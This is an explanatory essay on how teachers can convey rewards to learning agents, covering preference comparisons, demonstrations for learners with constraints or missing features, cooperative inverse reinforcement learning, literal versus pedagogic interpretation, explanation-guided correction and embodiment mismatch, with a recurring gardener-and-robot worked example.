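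Longer clips would expose the error, since over seven steps the learner earns 4 by going back and forth and only 3 by arriving. A clip of the learner standing beyond the door would also help. If the person prefers three steps of standing there to stepping forward, back and forward again, each step there must be worth more than 2/3. Walking to the door is then worth more than 7.5, and the learner goes in. So comparisons can remove the cycle if someone shows the person the right clips. The cycle also can't arise when a reward model gives a single score to a language model's whole answer, because the answer counts as one action.

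Comparisons don't show what people mean by "better", though. Someone may prefer a clip that ends one step from the door because of where the learner is heading, not because of anything that happened in the clip. A program that treats this preference as a reward for being near the door makes the mistake described in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' 2026 experiments with comparisons don't test this, because people didn't make the comparisons.

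The wording of the question probably matters too, since the two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) agreed more about completion than about naturalness. If a person is asked only which clip is better, the answer doesn't show whether they were judging completion or naturalness.

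## Teaching by demonstration when the learner cannot do what the teacher does

A teacher who can't state a reward can demonstrate the task instead. Demonstrations also avoid the question of what praise means. But the learner may be unable or unwilling to do what the teacher does. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that teaches cooking by showing a vegetarian how to roast a chicken.

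### A robot that can prune for only half the day

Suppose a gardener wants a robot to take over the garden. Let x be the share of the day spent pruning and y the share spent weeding. Neither can be negative, and together they can't exceed 1. A day's work is worth 0.6x + 0.4y, so the gardener does best by pruning all day. But the robot can prune for at most half the day because its motor overheats.

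The learner that Tschiatschek and colleagues study doesn't maximise an inferred reward. It matches the demonstration as closely as its constraints allow, by choosing the policy π that minimises

‖μ(π) − μ(demonstration)‖

among the policies that respect those constraints. Here μ lists the expected discounted amount of each feature, such as pruning or weeding, that a policy produces.

| The gardener shows (x, y) | Worth | The robot does | Worth |
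|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning all day (1, 0) | 0.6 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 |
| Half pruning, half weeding (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

After watching a gardener prune all day, a robot that can prune only until noon does so and then stands idle. The gardener never weeded, so weeding would take the robot further from the demonstration. The gardener would get more useful work from the robot by including some weeding in the demonstration, even if that made it a worse day's gardening.

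A learner that inferred a reward and maximised it might do no better. A day of pruning is consistent with any reward function in which pruning is worth at least 0 and at least as much as weeding. Weeding could be worth 0.4 or −0.4, so the robot can't tell whether to weed or stand idle in the afternoon.

Such a learner draws different conclusions from the divided day depending on which choices it assumes the gardener had. If it thinks the gardener was free to prune all day, only equal weights explain why the gardener stopped at noon. If it knows that the gardener kept to the robot's own limit, it infers that pruning is worth at least as much as weeding, and that weeding is worth at least 0. This second inference is correct, and more informative than what the learner could infer from the day of pruning. The mistaken belief in equal weights does no harm while the motor still overheats, provided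 the robot goes on dividing its day as the gardener did. With a new motor that does not overheat, the robot would see no reason to prune more than it weeds, and might weed all day for a reward of 0.4 when it could have had 0.6.

### Choosing what to show

A teacher who knows the learner's constraints can demonstrate the best behaviour that the learner can match. Finding that behaviour means solving a constrained MDP with the teacher's reward and the learner's constraints, which a linear program can do if the constraints are linear. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that the learner never does worse with this teacher than with one who demonstrates the best unconstrained behaviour. In the garden, the gain is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

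Some learners will violate a constraint if that lets them match the demonstration more closely. The teacher then has to predict how much violation the learner will accept for a closer match, and look for the demonstration that it predicts will lead the learner to earn the most reward.

The researchers tested this second kind of teacher on simulated learners in grids of 100 squares. The learners could collect objects with rewards of 1, 0.9 or 0.2. Green markers stood near the objects worth 1 and yellow markers near those worth 0.9, and most learners preferred to avoid some of the markers. The table shows each learner's average reward over ten random grids.

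| What the learner avoids | Teacher ignores this | Teacher allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.99 | 8.00 |
| Squares up to 1 step from a green marker | 0.01 | 7.20 |
| Also squares 2 steps from green, or on yellow | 0.01 | 4.86 |
| Also squares 1 step from yellow | 0.01 | 3.15 |
| Also squares 2 steps from yellow | 0.00 | 1.30 |

The learners in the table gave their constraints twice as much weight as matching the teacher. When they gave matching ten times as much weight, they collected about 8.4 with either teacher.

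For the learner that avoids nothing, the teacher who allowed for constraints did worse in two other results than the teacher who didn't, achieving 6.00 against 7.99 in one setting and 0.93 against 5.67 in another. This shouldn't happen, because one of the two starting points for the teacher's search is the reward that the learner infers from the ordinary demonstration. The 6.00 may be a misprint. That setting differs from the one in the table only in how much the learner cares about its constraints, and this learner has none, so the result should match the table's.

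### Discovering the learner's limits

A teacher who doesn't know the constraints generally can't do better than ignore them until the learner responds. Tschiatschek and colleagues therefore propose two methods in which the teacher repeatedly gives a demonstration, observes how the learner responds, and then chooses the next demonstration.

One method keeps a record of what the learner might be able to do, and shrinks it after each response. The learner's response is the closest it can get to the demonstration. If it can also mix any two behaviours it is capable of, then every behaviour z within its reach satisfies

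(demonstration − response) · (z − response) ≤ 0.

In the garden, the robot responds to (1, 0) with (0.5, 0), so the condition becomes 0.5 × (x − 0.5) ≤ 0. The teacher concludes that the robot can't prune for more than half the day. The best behaviour left is (0.5, 0.5), so the teacher demonstrates it in the second round and the robot matches it.

The other method chooses each demonstration by starting from the learner's latest response and moving in the direction of the true weights as far as any policy can reach. When the robot's response is (0.5, 0), the teacher demonstrates (0.8, 0.2). The robot then responds with (0.5, 0.2), which is worth 0.38. The next demonstration is (0.68, 0.32), and the robot's response is worth 0.428. Each round removes 40% of the remaining shortfall from 0.5.

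The shrinking method brings the learner within a chosen tolerance of the best it can do. For m linear constraints and d features, it takes at most on the order of m^d rounds. The stepping method may also need many rounds, but the learner improves in every one, as long as the teacher can always take a step of some minimum size. In simulations, both methods did nearly as well as a teacher who knew the constraints and better than a cautious teacher who assumed the learner had every constraint on the list. With the shrinking method, the learner's reward fell slightly after the third round because of approximations in the calculations.

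All these methods assume that the teacher knows the true weights, which a teacher with tacit knowledge can't supply. But a teacher who works within the learner's limits can produce the right demonstration by practical judgement, if that judgement still holds in a situation they rarely face. The gardener, for example, could put the shears away at noon and carry on working. Most gardeners would then start weeding without ever having given it a numerical value. Practical judgement is also enough for the shrinking method, which needs only the teacher's best behaviour within a known limit, but not for the stepping method, which uses the weights to choose a direction.

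Another assumption is that the teacher sees the learner's average behaviour exactly. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) lets the teacher see only one run per round. The teacher picks a starting state, watches the learner from there, and uses IRL to estimate the learner's policy. It then demonstrates a run that is difficult for the estimated policy compared with the target policy. The method was effective in a simulated driving task, but the learner had the same actions as the teacher, so the test doesn't show whether the method can find a learner's limits.

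### Features the learner does not perceive

A learner may be able to do everything the teacher does and still not perceive what the teacher cares about. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, contrast a human driver, who may judge a situation in high-level terms, with a car that has only distance sensors and cameras. They measure the danger by the *teaching risk*:

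ρ = max w · v

Here w is the list of true weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The maximum is over all feature changes v of length at most 1 that the learner can't perceive. The teaching risk is therefore the most the true reward can change, per unit of change in the features, without the learner noticing.

In the garden, scaling turns the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 into 0.83 and 0.55.

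| The robot perceives | Teaching risk |
|---|---|
| Pruning and weeding | 0 |
| Only pruning | 0.55 |
| Only weeding | 0.83 |
| Neither | 1 |

If the learner exactly matches the features it perceives, the difference in true reward between its behaviour and the teacher's is at most ρ times the distance between their features. Haug and colleagues also prove a bound for a learner that matches them only approximately:

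difference in reward < ε/σ + ρD

Here ε is an upper bound on how far the learner is from matching what it perceives, and D is the largest distance between the features of any two policies. σ is the smallest factor by which the learner's perception scales a change it can fully perceive.

Suppose the robot has a new motor but perceives only pruning, and the gardener shows it the divided day. The robot prunes for half the day and may weed or do nothing for the other half. It can lose up to 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.28 in the scaled units. If the gardener prunes all day instead, the robot does the same and loses nothing, because no time is left over. So the divided day, which suited the robot with the weak motor, is the riskier demonstration for this robot, and the gardener has to know which limitation the robot has.

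The general bound is looser. D is 1.41 in the garden, so the bound allows a loss of 0.78 whatever the gardener demonstrates. Haug and colleagues call their bound overly conservative, since their simulated learners often did well when the teaching risk was fairly high.

They give an example in which demonstrating the best policy is riskier than demonstrating a worse one. Five squares in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner perceives only whether it is in the middle square. The best policy goes right and alternates between the last two squares, averaging 0.75 per step. The learner cannot distinguish this from going left and alternating between the first two squares, which averages −0.75. If the teacher instead alternates between the middle square and the one to its right, the learner may still confuse right with left, but it then averages −0.25. This demonstration is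 safer only in the worst case, because a learner that is equally likely to go either way has an expected reward of 0 after either demonstration.

Haug and colleagues let the teacher give this learner new features, because more demonstrations would not help it tell left from right. A new feature could be an extra sensor for a robot, or something a person had overlooked and is now told about. In each round, the teacher adds the available feature that reduces the teaching risk most, then demonstrates the task again. In 100 simulated grids with 70 available features each, choosing features this way worked much better than choosing them at random. It did almost as well as simulating the learner's progress with every available feature, which takes far longer and requires the teacher to know how the learner learns.

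The teacher needs the true weights to calculate the teaching risk. If the teacher could add any feature, the best choice would be the reward function itself. The method is useful when the teacher knows the reward but can't pass it on directly, for example because no single sensor measures it.

### Paperclips and staples

A demonstration meant to teach a task can differ from the best performance of it, even if the teacher and the learner perceive the same things. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes teaching as a game between a human who knows the reward function and a robot that doesn't. Both players receive the human's reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning.

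In their example, the human makes office supplies once while the robot watches, and then the robot makes some. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. Two staples are then the most valuable thing the human can make. If the human makes them, a robot that assumes the human is simply maximising reward concludes that θ is below 0.5. It takes the average of the remaining values, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each.

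| The human makes | Worth to the human | The robot makes | Worth to the human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot. The robot ends up with a slightly wrong belief about θ but takes a better action. The same lesson produces a net gain whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55).

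The best action for teaching differs from the best action for doing the task here because the human and the robot have different options. The robot makes ten more items in total if it divides its effort, while the human makes two either way. If the robot could make 100 of one kind or 50 of each, its best choice would always correspond to the human's, and the human could teach it by doing the task well.

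In a larger test, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid with several areas of high reward. An expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. An instructive demonstration gave up some reward so that its features would be closer to those the robot would expect from someone with the true reward function. In the researchers' example, it visited two good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot inferred better rewards and earned more reward when it learned from instructive demonstrations than from expert ones.

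Real people may find this difficult. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that doing a task nearly optimally could be easier than teaching it optimally, because a teacher has to consider how the robot learns as well as the task. The simulated human had a model of the robot's learning algorithm, which few gardeners have.

### When the learner takes a lesson literally

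A learner can misread a demonstration by mistaking teaching for ordinary behavior, or the reverse. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, illustrate both mistakes with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

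Suppose the robot starts with a 50% chance that the grass is allowed, then sees someone use the pavement. It lowers that chance to 33% if it takes the walk literally, and to 0 if it assumes the person is teaching. A literal robot that watches a teacher is therefore less certain than it could be. A robot that expects teaching but watches an ordinary walker becomes certain that the grass is not allowed, and it is wrong a third of the time.

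Milli and Dragan prove in two steps that the literal mistake is the safer one. Let U be the reward that the human and the robot share.

1. With a human who teaches the literal robot, U is at least as high as with the same robot and a human who doesn't teach, because the lesson is meant for that robot.
2. With a human who doesn't teach, U is at least as high for the literal robot as for one that expects teaching, because the literal robot responds in the best way to such a human.

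So a literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching with a human who isn't.

They checked this with demonstrations from 60 people, who earned two cents a point for crossing a grid of coloured tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost them 2 points per step. Half the participants were told that another person would learn from their route and that they would also earn that person's points. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours and to walk in loops over safe tiles. When people weren't teaching, a robot that took demonstrations literally inferred the rewards more accurately than one that expected teaching, as predicted. But the literal robot did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan found some evidence that this is because people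 differ in how much they adapt their behaviour to teach. Letting the robot estimate how much each person did so did not help.

The experiment may make literal reading look safer than it is. A robot that considered a wide range of rewards could conclude that someone walking in loops enjoyed the tiles, but this robot considered only two values for each colour, 0 and −2. The proof also covers only the task that the human is teaching for, so it doesn't apply to the garden robot that took the divided day literally, concluded that pruning and weeding were equally valuable, and then got a new motor.

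### Asking the learner what it has inferred

The gardener could find such errors by checking what the robot has inferred. Sanneman and Shah (2021) argue in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* that people teach more efficiently if they can see the gaps in a learner's understanding of the reward, and they propose an experiment to compare ways of explaining reward functions. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, let the person correct the explanation as well as see it.

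In the main example, a car learns from recordings in which the driver always stops for a person crossing the road with dogs. The recordings never show dogs on their own. The car could infer that it should stop for people, for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. The method separates these possibilities.

1. The car infers a reward function from a set of ranked runs.
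2. A tester picks a situation from the recordings, such as a person with a dog, and asks the car to explain its reward there.
3. The car gives the reward and the contribution of each feature.
4. The tester approves the explanation, corrects it, or compares it with the explanation from another reward function that fits the runs.
5. The car discards reward functions that conflict with the answer, and repeats the test.

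If the explanation gives dogs little weight, the tester can see, without putting a dog in front of the car, that the car might not stop for a dog on its own.

In simulations, the learned rewards often failed in new environments because two features had always occurred together in training. The table shows the average reward in those environments when the learner used only the ranked runs and when it also received comparisons between explanations.

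| Task | Ranked runs alone | With compared explanations | With the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing safe roads | −6.20 | −4.41 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 |

The form of the explanation mattered. Some explanations showed how strongly each feature affected the reward, but not whether it raised or lowered it, so the learner knew that dogs mattered but not whether they were good or bad. With these explanations, the average in the dog task was −15.6, far worse than with none.

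This method only partly helps a teacher whose knowledge is tacit. To correct an explanation exactly, the teacher must state how much each feature should count. If the reward is a weighted sum, one exact correction contains all the weights, so a teacher who could give it could already have written the reward function.

A tester who compares two explanations only has to recognize the better one. Mahmud and colleagues calculate that each comparison of two random explanations halves the remaining possibilities on average, so seven comparisons would remove 99% of them, but they used 64 for the simpler rewards and 256 for the others. They also assume that the tester can reason about what makes a situation good or bad and always answers correctly, and they report no tests with people.

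A driver who has never tried to describe good driving could probably still notice that an explanation wrongly ignores dogs. Choosing between weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is much harder. Polanyi's witness could recognise a nose in a picture, but might not have recognised it from its length in millimetres. To check the weights, it would probably work better to show the gardener two days of work and ask which is better. Explanations are more useful for finding a missing feature, but the tester has to notice the omission, because a learner that doesn't perceive weeding can't mention it.

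An explanation of the reward also doesn't reveal the learner's limits. If the robot stands idle all afternoon, the gardener needs to know both what its motor can do and what the robot has learned about weeding.

### Demonstrators with different bodies

Robots increasingly learn from people who demonstrate with their own hands. These demonstrations record positions but not the commands a robot would need, and a person's arm may move in ways that the robot can't. In much of the work on this problem, the learner sorts the demonstrations so that the teacher doesn't have to adapt them.

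According to the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025), Cao and Sadigh trained a model to predict which action would produce each demonstrated movement, and to output "None" if no action would. The learner then ignores the demonstrations it can't follow. The survey notes that such a model can be hard to learn accurately. Another method scores how feasible each demonstration is and gives more weight to the feasible ones.

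Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, use the robot's own experience to estimate which demonstrated movements it can make. As the robot practises, one network learns to reconstruct the robot's movements. If the network reconstructs a demonstrated movement badly, the robot has probably never made a similar one, so that movement gets a weight near 0, while familiar movements get a weight near 1. A second network learns to tell the robot's movements from the weighted demonstrations, and the robot gets reward for movements that this network classifies as demonstrations. As the robot learns to make more kinds of movement, more of the demonstrations get a high weight.

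They tested this on a simulated point that had to travel 8 metres without exceeding a speed limit. In one test, half of the 20 demonstrations were too fast. The new method succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 15% for the same method without weights. In another test, the demonstrations followed five paths, only two of which were possible within the limit, and the success rates were 100% with weights and 50% without. Each figure comes from 20 training runs. The team also applied the method to a four-legged robot that reaches for and grasps objects.

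A robot that judges feasibility by experience can mistake a movement it has never tried for one it can't make. Takebayashi and colleagues reduce this risk by accepting less familiar movements as training goes on. Their method doesn't require the teacher to know the robot's limits or provide any numerical values. But both simulated tests included demonstrations that the learner could follow. If every demonstration shows a full day of pruning and the robot can't prune in the afternoon, ignoring the part it can't do leaves it with no example of what to do then.
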